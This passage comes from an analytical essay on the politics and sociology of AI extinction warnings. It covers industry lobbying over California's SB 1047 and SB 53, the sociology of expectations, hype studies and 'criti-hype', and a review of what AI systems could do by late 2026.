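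Later events fit less well with the claim that OpenAI used talk of extinction to get regulation. By August 2024, California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author to oppose it, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be disastrous.

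Someone who believes the capture hypothesis could reply that OpenAI wanted only rules it could shape. That is possible, but then we would expect firms to warn when they expect friendly regulation and reassure when they expect unfriendly regulation. To test this fairly, an analyst would have to classify the proposed rules first and then count the firms' statements month by month, because it is too easy to pick a few well-known dates that fit a story.

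### Which rules the firms supported

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued them over catastrophes. Most start-ups could not spend $100 million on one model, so the costs of the bill would have fallen mainly on large firms.

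Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to the bill. Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it to, among other things, limit the state's power to punish a developer before any disaster had happened. Lawmakers made many of the changes, and in August 2024 Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

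OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the prediction that firms oppose rules that bind them. The prediction also fits *Time*'s June 2023 report that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. But Meta also opposed the bill, and its leaders had not signed the extinction statement. A simpler explanation is that large companies tend to resist costly regulation whether or not they warn of extinction.

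Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, supported SB 1047, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. These exceptions matter because people often talk about "the industry's interest" as though everyone in the industry shared it. Ylikoski distinguishes interests that members of a group share as individuals from interests they have as a collective, which they can pursue only by acting together. OpenAI might lose from a law that many of its engineers consider good for themselves and their families.

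California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, makes developers report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. The most demanding rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, and noted that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed.

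A supporter of the capture hypothesis could say that Anthropic backed a law that would cost it little and might be more expensive for less careful rivals. Someone who trusts Anthropic could say that it adopted the practices the law requires because it believed in the danger, and supported the law for the same reason. Both explanations are consistent with Anthropic's support for the law. However, the law is weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to keep out newcomers, since small firms escape its heaviest requirements.

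The AI industry also funded opposing political groups before the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, a group that opposes separate AI rules in each state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

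After the elections, the news outlet Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. The results are weak evidence of why anyone gave money. The donations are better evidence, because senior people at two companies paid for opposing campaigns even though both companies' chief executives had signed the extinction statement. An interest that all AI firms share cannot explain that difference.

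### Who else gives warnings

The evidence counts against the prediction that people with no stake rarely warn. Signatories of the 2023 statement such as Alan Robock and Angela Kane are early counterexamples. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Many of these researchers gain when people consider AI important, but most do not run companies that would benefit from barriers to competition.

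In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Many people outside the companies are therefore willing to support stricter limits than the companies' leaders are, which is hard to explain if the warnings are mainly a way to help the companies.

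A more modest hypothesis, consistent with this evidence, is that many people warn for their own reasons and the warnings that suit large companies spread furthest. Ylikoski calls this kind of account non-intentional filtering and compares it to natural selection. Such filtering could happen without anyone planning it if journalists more readily quote a chief executive who fears extinction than a climate scientist who does, or if conferences invite speakers their sponsors like.

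An analyst could test this by comparing warnings that are backed by similar evidence but differ in how useful they are to AI firms. If the more useful warnings got more coverage, that would support the hypothesis. The analyst would also have to account for fame, since Hinton's warnings received enormous attention after he left Google.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing, ordinary shareholders would have almost no control. A trust whose trustees may not directly own company stock elects most of the board. The seven co-founders' holding company has a special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

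The pledge would be surprising if the founders mainly wanted personal wealth. The arrangement makes more sense if they want influence, or if they believe the extinction claim and worry that investors would make them neglect safety. Anthropic's founders gain from its success in all of these cases, so a critic who points this out is right but has not yet identified the goal that would explain their warnings.

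Risk warnings in a company's securities filings are poor evidence for either side of the debate over whether AI warnings are motivated by self-interest. US securities law requires companies to tell investors about significant risks, and leaving one out can lead to lawsuits. Lawyers would want a serious danger listed whether the founders feared it, doubted it or hoped it would make the product sound powerful.

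Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon more obviously hurt the company. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

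In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

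The dispute is some evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep limits on its technology. But those limits concerned weapons and surveillance, so the dispute has little direct bearing on extinction. Anthropic's refusal also fits a commercial explanation, because a reputation for principle may help it recruit researchers and attract other customers. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how much Anthropic's leaders expected to lose by refusing.

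OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job.

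If the researchers are right, this could be an example of intentional filtering. A company might gain from general talk about powerful AI and still want to control what outsiders learn about its own models. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. Ylikoski's contrastive approach suggests comparing the researchers' treatment with that of employees who made similar disclosures about subjects unrelated to safety. If OpenAI treated those employees more leniently, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

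### The same test for other groups

Researchers have interests even when they have no financial stake. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of physics, studied why most high-energy physicists came to favour a "charm" model of newly found particles over a rival "colour" model between 1974 and 1976. He argued that charm let more physicists use skills they already had, so they worked on it and produced results that supported it, and it became generally accepted without anyone planning it.

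A similar process could operate in AI safety and AI ethics, since researchers in both fields have skills they want to use. The critics of Pickering whom Golinski cites would add that evidence also limits what researchers can conclude.

Funders can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Ylikoski discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's suggestion that military money affected which questions physicists came to consider meaningful, even though many of them had their own reasons for the work. Philanthropists who fear extinction may have affected AI safety in the same way. For example, a student may take a grant to study how models deceive people simply because the problem is interesting.

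| Group | Possible gain | What fits an interest explanation | What fits it badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and their funders | Jobs, grants, influence on policy | Fear of catastrophe brings the field money | Some researchers leave well-paid jobs or call for a halt to the work |
| AI ethics scholars | Academic posts, grants, a role in regulation | Attention to present harms raises demand for their skills | Some criticise companies that employ or fund them |
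| Firms and investors who deny the risk | Fewer rules, faster sales | Andreessen Horowitz dismisses the danger and funds campaigns against state rules | Many sceptics own no AI company and make the same arguments |

The evidence in the last column has alternative explanations too. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have been a sacrifice, but it also brought public attention. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She later founded a research institute, so criticism that leads to the loss of a job can still help a career eventually.

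Sceptics may also have professional reasons for their view. The geophysicist Edward Bullard, whom Ylikoski quotes, observed that experts have a considerable investment in orthodoxy. They have learned to interpret their data in the old way, and have prepared lectures and perhaps written books based on it. Changing their minds means admitting to "a partially misspent youth". A professor who has argued for decades that machines cannot really think may therefore find the extinction claim unwelcome. A safety researcher who has spent a decade preparing for a catastrophe may likewise be reluctant to accept good evidence that it will not happen.

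## The sociology of expectations: how statements about the future attract resources

An analyst can study what happens after an AI warning without deciding why people gave it. In the sociology of expectations, an expectation is a public statement about a technology's future that attracts money, people or rules in the present. A company that promises a cure within ten years may raise money and hire chemists this month, long before anyone knows whether it will work.

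Scholars founded the Expectations Network in 2002 to study such effects. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) drew the early research together. In its account, expectations guide research, justify spending, give people roles and help them prepare for risks.

Audétat's *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (2022) describes an early example, Ulrike Felt's study of how the press in the United States, Switzerland, Germany and Austria covered a new class of superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) between 1987 and 1989. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and a race with Japan, while the European papers speculated far less about future uses. The physicists were short of money, and Felt argued that press coverage helped them bargain for funding. The coverage also helped officials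 justify their funding decisions.

### The promise-requirement cycle

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. One of van Lente's cases was membrane technology, which uses thin materials to filter liquids and gases. The process goes roughly like this:

1. **Someone voices a promise.** It is often vague. Most listeners already expect technical progress of some kind, so the speaker only has to persuade them that membranes will be part of it.
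2. **Firms and funders put it on their agenda.** They do this partly because their rivals have. At conferences, engineers asked one another about Shell's plans, Japan's research programmes and companies in California.
3. **The promise becomes a requirement.** Firms now feel they must act or be left behind, and researchers have to say what exactly the technology will do.
4. **The promise protects the work.** Researchers get money and time, and can answer criticism of poor early results by saying that it is too soon to judge.

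Eventually the researchers have to produce something. As Audétat notes, the result can differ greatly from what they promised, as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round.

The cycle does not fit every case. Some technologies work, but investors lose interest and drop them after a round or two of funding. Others keep getting money without ever delivering the breakthrough.

Even studying a promise can make it more credible. One of van Lente's interviewees reasoned that membrane technology must matter because someone from a university was now writing its history.

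### Past promises and the certainty trough

People judge new promises partly by what they remember of old ones. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied this in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Many researchers thought the rest would be easy once they overcame the body's immediate rejection of a pig organ, but they then ran into further immune barriers.

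Almost everyone Brown and Michael interviewed told this story of early promise and later disappointment, but they disagreed about whether stem cells, the new hope of the time, would follow the same course. A kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles with stem cells, because putting a pig's kidney into a human was "an unnatural thing to do", while a biotechnology researcher expected them to meet the same barriers.

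Brown and Michael use "retrospecting prospects" to mean recalling how people once imagined the future, and "prospecting retrospects" to mean using those memories to argue about what will happen next. Both are common in arguments about AI. A sceptic might recall the machines that researchers promised in the 1960s, and someone who fears extinction might recall the experts who dismissed neural networks.

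Confidence in a technology also depends on how close someone is to the research, but MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that it does not simply rise with closeness. The people who produce the knowledge tend to be uncertain, because they have seen how easily things go wrong in a laboratory. People who only use the knowledge are more certain, and people who oppose the technology or back a rival to it are uncertain again. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the users are in a dip, the "certainty trough".

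Brown and Michael amend the idea of the certainty trough in two ways. First, scientists seeking investment often sound certain in public even if they have doubts in the laboratory. Second, the trough can shrink, as it did when xenotransplantation disappointed the people who had been counting on it.

The certainty trough could explain some AI warnings without assuming a sales motive. Engineers who train AI models see them misbehave, so they may doubt that anyone can control them, while customers who see only the finished product feel safe. The head of an AI company is both an insider and a salesperson, and might express doubt to colleagues and confidence to investors. To test this explanation, an analyst would have to measure people's distance from the research and ask them separately how sure they are that AI will work and how sure they are that people can control it. Their answers would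 not establish who is right.

### Do warnings work like promises?

In at least one famous case, a frightening expectation attracted resources as effectively as any hopeful one. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Audétat recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and that it encouraged him to warn that others had to develop such a bomb before the Nazis did. His warnings later helped persuade the US government to fund the research.

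Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, argue that people on both sides of the AI debate use the idea of AI to move readers towards a particular future. They analysed 31 texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people with deeply negative views of AI's future. Close reading can show what writers want their readers to do, but showing whether readers did it requires other evidence, such as budgets and laws.

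Extinction warnings are also harder to check than promises. Someone who promises a better membrane must eventually show one that works. If AI does not cause extinction, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked. Funders can still ask for results along the way, such as experiments on whether AI models resist correction.

Promises and warnings also differ in where they direct resources. A promise usually attracts money to building the technology, while a warning can attract it to safety research, regulation or a campaign for a ban, or to building the dangerous technology first, as Szilard's did. An analyst who finds that a warning raised money therefore still has to find out who received it.

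### Why pessimistic stories about AI spread

In 2017 a pupil of about 16 told Audétat that machines would soon do everything, so what he was learning at school would be useless and he would have no job. Audétat traces this fear largely to a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated how well future AI and robots could do the tasks in 702 occupations, and concluded that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Newspapers turned this into a prediction that half of all jobs would disappear by 2034, and consultancies, banks and pundits added their own predictions.

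Audétat's explanation begins with competition for attention. The internet gave people far more to read and watch but no more time to do it, so researchers and companies had to tell more striking stories. Around 2000, promoters of nanotechnology and other new fields told hopeful stories about curing cancer and slowing ageing. Audétat suggests that these stories eventually became too optimistic to believe, and that stories of disruption then seemed more credible. The predictions became more moderate in March 2018, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a scandal broke over the political use of Facebook data.

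There is fairly good evidence that the 2013 Oxford study drew others to the subject. Audétat cites a review of about 200 reports on the future of work published between 2013 and 2018, two-thirds of them in the last two years of that period. The evidence that the study's pessimism attracted them is weaker. Audétat contrasts it with a 2014 Pew Research Center report, which forecast that new jobs would balance the lost ones and got almost no coverage. But he points out that the Pew report also lacked a striking number, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in attention was due to pessimism.

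It is also unclear how far the account applies to extinction. Investors can profit from job losses that hurt workers. In 2015, the bank Merrill Lynch included an $8 trillion reduction in employment costs in its prediction of AI's annual economic impact. Nobody profits from extinction, although a warning about it may still persuade investors that AI is powerful.

Audétat also thought stories about general AI were disconnected from computer science. The journal accepted the article on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has improved so much since then that any explanation of why frightening stories spread now has to cover what the systems can do as well as how the media work.

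### Galanos's study of AI booms

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) examines how AI researchers themselves deal with expectations. It draws on documents from the booms of 1960–1975 and 1980–1990 and the quieter years between them. Galanos also interviewed 25 UK-based AI specialists between 2017 and 2020, 19 of whom worked in a joint AI and robotics programme of two universities.

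Much AI work continued under other names during what people in the field often call "winters", the periods when promises fail and funding dries up. Galanos therefore found the idea of winters misleading. One interviewee, who could choose the title of her master's degree in 2000, picked informatics because artificial intelligence sounded old-fashioned.

Funders can also benefit from disappointment with a field. In 1973 Sir James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Galanos cites archival work by the historian Jon Agar, who found that the council had steered Lighthill towards this conclusion.

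Many of the interviewees worried that hype would make people expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. One robot maker had got around the problem by building robotic tables. People expect a humanoid robot to behave like a human and are disappointed when it doesn't, but they expect nothing from a table, so one that moves by itself seems like magic.

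Galanos concludes that AI researchers must either overpromise or ally themselves with "doomsayers", for example by joining institutions for ethical AI as experts on the technology's dangers. Both choices suit a government that wants to look pioneering and protective. The interviews support the point about overpromising, but the choice seems too stark, since a researcher can also describe modest work accurately and accept a smaller grant. Galanos acknowledges that the sample provides little evidence about Silicon Valley. Interviewees can also report that they exaggerated, but showing that this won them the money would require the funders' records.

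*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 into policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos found that the warnings came from prestigious people in other fields and that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. This was no longer true by 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on extinction. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos discusses Hinton's influence and adds that researchers in an older, rule-based tradition of AI, who remember earlier losses of funding, have often criticised such warnings.

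### From a warning to a government office

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that talk of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. They are critical of the warnings. In a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, they found many bold claims with little support. One of their examples of political influence is the European Union, and an analyst could trace it through the promise-requirement cycle as follows:

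| Step | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone voices the warning | The Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 | The text, its date and earlier versions of the same warning |
| Officials put it on the agenda | In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament | Drafts of the speech, or officials' accounts of why the phrase is there |
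| It becomes a requirement | The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Successive drafts of the law, to see whether this duty appeared or grew after the warning |
| It protects the work | The Commission set up an AI Office in 2024 to enforce the rules on such models | Spending on loss of control, and officials' answers to people who called that risk speculative |

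Von der Leyen used the statement's words in her speech, so the link between the two is strong. The speech's link to the law is much weaker, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and committees of the European Parliament voted for rules on large AI models on 11 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the statement came out.

The last link is also uncertain, since the AI Office deals with many matters besides extinction. Bareis and colleagues point out that Bengio became chair of a group working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in October 2024. But he is one of the world's best-known computer scientists, so the Commission might have chosen him anyway.

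Checking dates can rule out some links between warnings and funding. Galanos mentions that Stephen Hawking warned of AI's catastrophic future at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge. The institute already had funding by then, so Hawking's speech cannot have won it, although earlier warnings might have.

An analyst should also look at cases where the cycle stopped. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic harm that Governor Newsom vetoed. Because of the veto, the warning led only to a proposed requirement. Comparing the two cases might show what a warning needs besides famous signatories, such as a legislature that is already writing a law.

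Bareis and colleagues are less careful about US federal policy. They say ties between Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking. But Andreessen attacked that agenda in a 2023 essay, and evidence that someone has political influence does not show how they use it.

### Expectations that came true

Even complete evidence at every step would not show whether the extinction claim is true, because the promise-requirement cycle describes expectations that came true as well as those that failed. Audétat lists gene therapy, blockchain and the human genome project, which did produce a human genome, among the fields that went through the cycle.

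It can also be hard to tell when an expectation has failed. The researcher who expected stem cells to hit brick walls told Brown and Michael that gene therapy had more or less died. Regulators have since approved gene therapies for a form of inherited blindness and for sickle cell disease. Xenotransplantation has also revived. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a gene-edited pig into a living patient.

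A critic might argue that we should doubt the extinction claim because most expectations that go through the cycle fail. Audétat thinks that failures probably far outnumber the technologies that reach the market, which is a fair reason to be wary of a start-up's promises. But the critic would also have to show that warnings of catastrophe fail about as often as promises of new products do. Even a high failure rate might not be enough, because if nine out of ten such warnings were false, this one would still have a 10% chance of being true.

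## Hype studies and the charge that critics amplify hype

Calling an AI warning hype is a stronger claim than calling it an expectation. An expectation can be modest and accurate, such as a battery maker's forecast of a 5% improvement that its tests support. Hype, as most researchers use the word, is promotion that spreads widely, stirs strong emotions and exaggerates. To show that a warning exaggerates a danger, a critic has to know something about how large the danger is.

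### What researchers mean by hype

The communication scholar Devon Powers defines hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion", which ends in a crisis of value. Bourne (2024) explains in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism* that this crisis arises because people know that promoters exaggerate, and their excitement tends to turn into suspicion. The backlash then keeps people talking. Bourne adds that promotion can exaggerate risks as well as benefits, and includes "doomsday hype" in an analysis of the AI boom.

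Bourne also thinks the largest technology firms can start a hype cycle whenever they want and perhaps sustain it indefinitely, because they control so much of the advertising and media that people see. Some of Bourne's own examples count against this. Google promoted Google Glass, and both Google and Amazon launched social networks, but all of these failed.

In *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT and its rivals became famous, using the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis found four recurring themes: chatbots as sources of knowledge, chatbots as uncanny, a battle between technology giants, and a future of either apocalypse or near-religious salvation. On this account, talk of extinction helped make chatbots exciting.

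Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, and argues that the people who drive it don't care whether what they say is true. By that definition, a critic has to show that the extinction claim is implausible before classifying it as hype. The media researcher Peter Vasterman avoids this requirement by leaving exaggeration out of his definition of media hype, so an analyst can study a wave of news coverage without judging the story behind it. Bareis rejects that approach because exaggeration seems to be the core of hype. Both definitions are workable, but a critic who finds media hype in Vasterman's sense can't conclude from it that the story is hype in Bareis's sense.

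### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known picture of hype, the hype cycle, is a commercial product. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew the first one in 1995. It plots expectations of a new technology over time. Expectations climb from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and level off at a "plateau of productivity". Gartner presents the charts as a way to tell hype from what is commercially viable.

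Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, called the hype cycle a folk theory, meaning a plausible story that people believe because it is widely accepted. Bareis cites Rip's criticism that the chart has no empirical basis. Many technologies never recover from the trough, and others improve steadily without much excitement.

For *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) interviewed the Gartner analysts who make the hype cycle charts. The analysts described a technology's position as a judgement call, based on market forecasts, conversations with sellers and customers, and sometimes Google Trends. Dozens of them might argue over a single chart. One analyst said that they never move a technology backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, but Gartner moved two AI technologies backwards in 2024. Another recalled that the charts had left out the smartphone.

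A commentator who says that AI is near its peak, and that fears of extinction will soon look silly, relies on this folk theory. Even if every technology did follow the curve, it would only predict how people will feel about AI, and public interest in a danger can collapse while the danger grows.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and inflates promoters' claims about a technology's power. Vinsel's targets included the documentary *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

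Suppose an advertising firm tells its clients that it can steer what people buy, and a critic then warns that the firm can control people's minds. The critic has accepted the sales pitch without checking how well the advertising works, and has only presented the firm's power as bad instead of good. If the advertising works badly, the critic has given the firm free publicity and drawn attention away from more ordinary problems. The historian David Brock calls such fears "wishful worries", or "problems that it would be nice to have".

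Others soon applied the idea to extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* argued that the media were inflating the letter's claims, and that an AI takeover makes a more exciting story than the struggle for housing or a living wage. Vice introduced a podcast episode with Vinsel by describing AI that fires nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips.

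The extension fits some people better than others. A journalist who repeats an executive's prediction without checking it is doing roughly what Vinsel described. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, can form a view of it without relying on company publicity. The fear is also older than the industry. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that we might expect machines to take control eventually.

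To show that a particular warning is criti-hype, an analyst would need to:

1. Find the claim about AI's power that the warning depends on.
2. Trace that claim to a promoter, and check whether the speaker also had independent evidence.
3. Show that the evidence does not support the claim.
4. Show that the warning fails without it.

The third step is to rebut at least part of the warning on its merits. The UMBAU article mostly skips this step. It says that the letter's central claim is evidently nonsense, and that ChatGPT is a text generator with no consciousness and no idea what it is doing. But a system might be dangerous without being conscious, so the article needs more argument.

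Critics of hype can amplify it too. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), Bareis says that criticising a story about rogue AI also publicises it and takes up attention that other problems need. Bareis belongs to a group of researchers who began meeting in 2024 to develop what they call critical hype studies, and says they are still looking for a solution. Critics could avoid the problem by saying nothing, but that would leave false claims unanswered.

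Vinsel later advised scholars to choose different subjects. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticises scholars who deplore the harms of technology but study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. His advice is reasonable for someone who wants to reduce present suffering, but poor for someone trying to prevent a new kind of accident, because that work has to start before anyone is hurt.

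### Hype as a con

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, treat hype as a deception to expose. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants for their probability of doom. Bender and Hanna thought this was the wrong question to ask when people were already using AI to make fake pornography and choose targets in war.

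In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argued that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because saying a system could kill everyone implies that it is powerful. So-called boosters and doomers both say that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and they disagree only about whether the outcome will be good or bad.

The comparison fairly describes some people, but it doesn't show that the shared belief is false. Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons also agree that the weapons are powerful. Many people who fear extinction reject the idea that AI is inevitable, which is why they campaign for a pause or a ban.

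Hanna supports the comparison by saying that boosters and doomers are often the same people or move in the same circles. Hanna's example is *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which humanity dies. Hanna says its lead author works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the year before the scenario came out, because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly.

Bender's most useful idea is "citations to the future", in which people excuse a product's present faults by pointing to what a later version will do. Nobody sells a car that does 35 miles to the gallon by saying that a later one will do 50. Bender thinks AI may be the only technology that people judge this way, but researchers promoted membranes and pig organs similarly. Bender's objection is a good reason not to buy a faulty product, but a weaker reason to dismiss a warning, because people who want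 to prevent a future danger have to talk about the future.

The case for a con also depends on what AI can do. Bender describes a language model as a system that models which bits of words go with which others. Its output looks like something a person might say, but the system has no access to what the words mean. Bender also says that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". If she is right, doomers fear capabilities that the technology doesn't have.

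### A symmetrical sociology of hype

Pollock and Williams follow Bloor's symmetry principle and don't decide in advance whether hype is true or false. Hype sometimes misleads people and inflates a bubble, and sometimes helps them work together on something useful. Pollock and Williams want to find out how some promises come to seem realistic while others get dismissed, and who makes those judgments.

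Pollock and Williams start with the traces that hype leaves, such as news articles, social media posts and internet searches. Researchers can count these to see when interest rises and use software to detect when the tone becomes more negative. The counts measure how much people are talking, but not which statements affect decisions. People make many of those decisions in private meetings, so Pollock and Williams also recommend years of fieldwork.

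Their fieldwork was about business technology. Companies often pay industry analysts, such as those at Gartner, for advice on what to buy. Technology sellers employ specialists in "analyst relations" to win these analysts over. According to Pollock's *Appendix Research Design and Methods*, the researchers spent about 800 hours observing a professional body for these specialists between 2009 and 2019, and carried out more than 140 interviews. Pollock first gained access by introducing himself at the body's Christmas event.

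One start-up they followed, Juvo, gave people with little access to banks a digital financial identity. Its first pitch failed to interest the analysts. According to Pollock and Williams, Juvo then described its product as "financial identity as a service", which fitted the way the analysts divided up the market. The analysts endorsed it, and it secured a partnership with Mastercard. The case shows how a company can gain credibility by changing how it describes its product, although we can't tell from a single success how much the new pitch mattered compared with the product itself.

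Long fieldwork can also bring researchers too close to their subjects. Pollock won election to the professional body's board and helped run its annual awards for analysts. This gave him access an outsider would not have had, but also a stake in the organisation he was studying.

A researcher could study extinction warnings in the same way, by finding the people who judge which warnings are credible. They might include journal editors, government advisers and staff at organisations that test AI models, such as METR. The researcher would watch them decide which warnings to act on, and return later to see whether new evidence had changed their standards. Some of this work is already commercial. Pollock and Williams report that analyst firms have divided generative AI into several markets, including "AI safety tooling".

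Such a study might explain why a minister believed one warning and ignored another, but it would not show whether the minister was right. An analyst who wants to call a warning exaggerated has to set aside the symmetrical method and look at the AI systems.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Some claims about AI's power had come true well before late 2026. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, earned a silver-medal score by solving four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People translated the problems into Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and AlphaProof then wrote its proofs in Lean. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language.

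The Lean proofs are unusually good evidence against the idea that AI produces only plausible-looking text, because fluent writing doesn't impress a proof checker.

The argument that AI could cause extinction depends on what AI systems can do. Bender could still be right that language models don't understand what words mean, but a system that doesn't understand mathematics in her sense can evidently solve problems that most people who study the subject can't.

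Other claims had not come true by early December 2026. Some people who fear extinction expect AI to improve itself rapidly without human help. AI was doing some AI research, but people still directed it. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, which may yet come true.

The economic promises are still in dispute. In the discussion that Hendrix hosted in March 2026, Belsunces Gonçalves said that AI could not earn enough to repay the huge sums invested in it. In a clip played at the start, Elon Musk said AI might be smarter than any human "by the end of this year", or the following year at the latest. His forecast is also hard to judge, because the later deadline has not passed and the answer will depend on which abilities count.

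| Claim about AI's power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can solve very hard mathematical problems and prove its answers | Borne out |
| AI can replace human researchers in improving AI | Not borne out, though AI does some of the work |
| AI will repay the money invested in it | Unsettled |
| AI can escape human control permanently | Not borne out |

A critic can therefore still call particular claims hype, but can no longer dismiss the extinction claim by saying that AI is just a chatbot that doesn't work. The progress in mathematics gives some support to the first premise of the argument for extinction, that AI systems will become extremely powerful. It gives much less support to the second, that they would then destroy humanity, because a very capable system might remain easy to correct.

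The results also don't prove that everyone who made bold claims in 2023 had good reasons for them. A promoter can claim more than the evidence supports and still turn out to be right, so someone investigating hype should ask what the speaker knew at the time as well as what happened later.

Some of Bender and Hanna's other criticisms don't depend on AI being weak. Fake pornography does more harm when the images are convincing, and a company that can replace its writers has more power over them than one with a faulty chatbot. Their concern that hospitals will use unreliable AI to decide which patients to see first does depend on how often the system makes mistakes. A critic would need to test that system, since a proof in mathematics is little evidence of how it performs in a hospital.

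## Performativity: how talk of AI risk can change the risk

Performativity is the capacity of a statement or model to change the thing it describes. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. Critics who think AI warnings feed a dangerous race rely on this idea. So do the people who give the warnings, since they hope to prevent what they predict.

### From bets to bank runs

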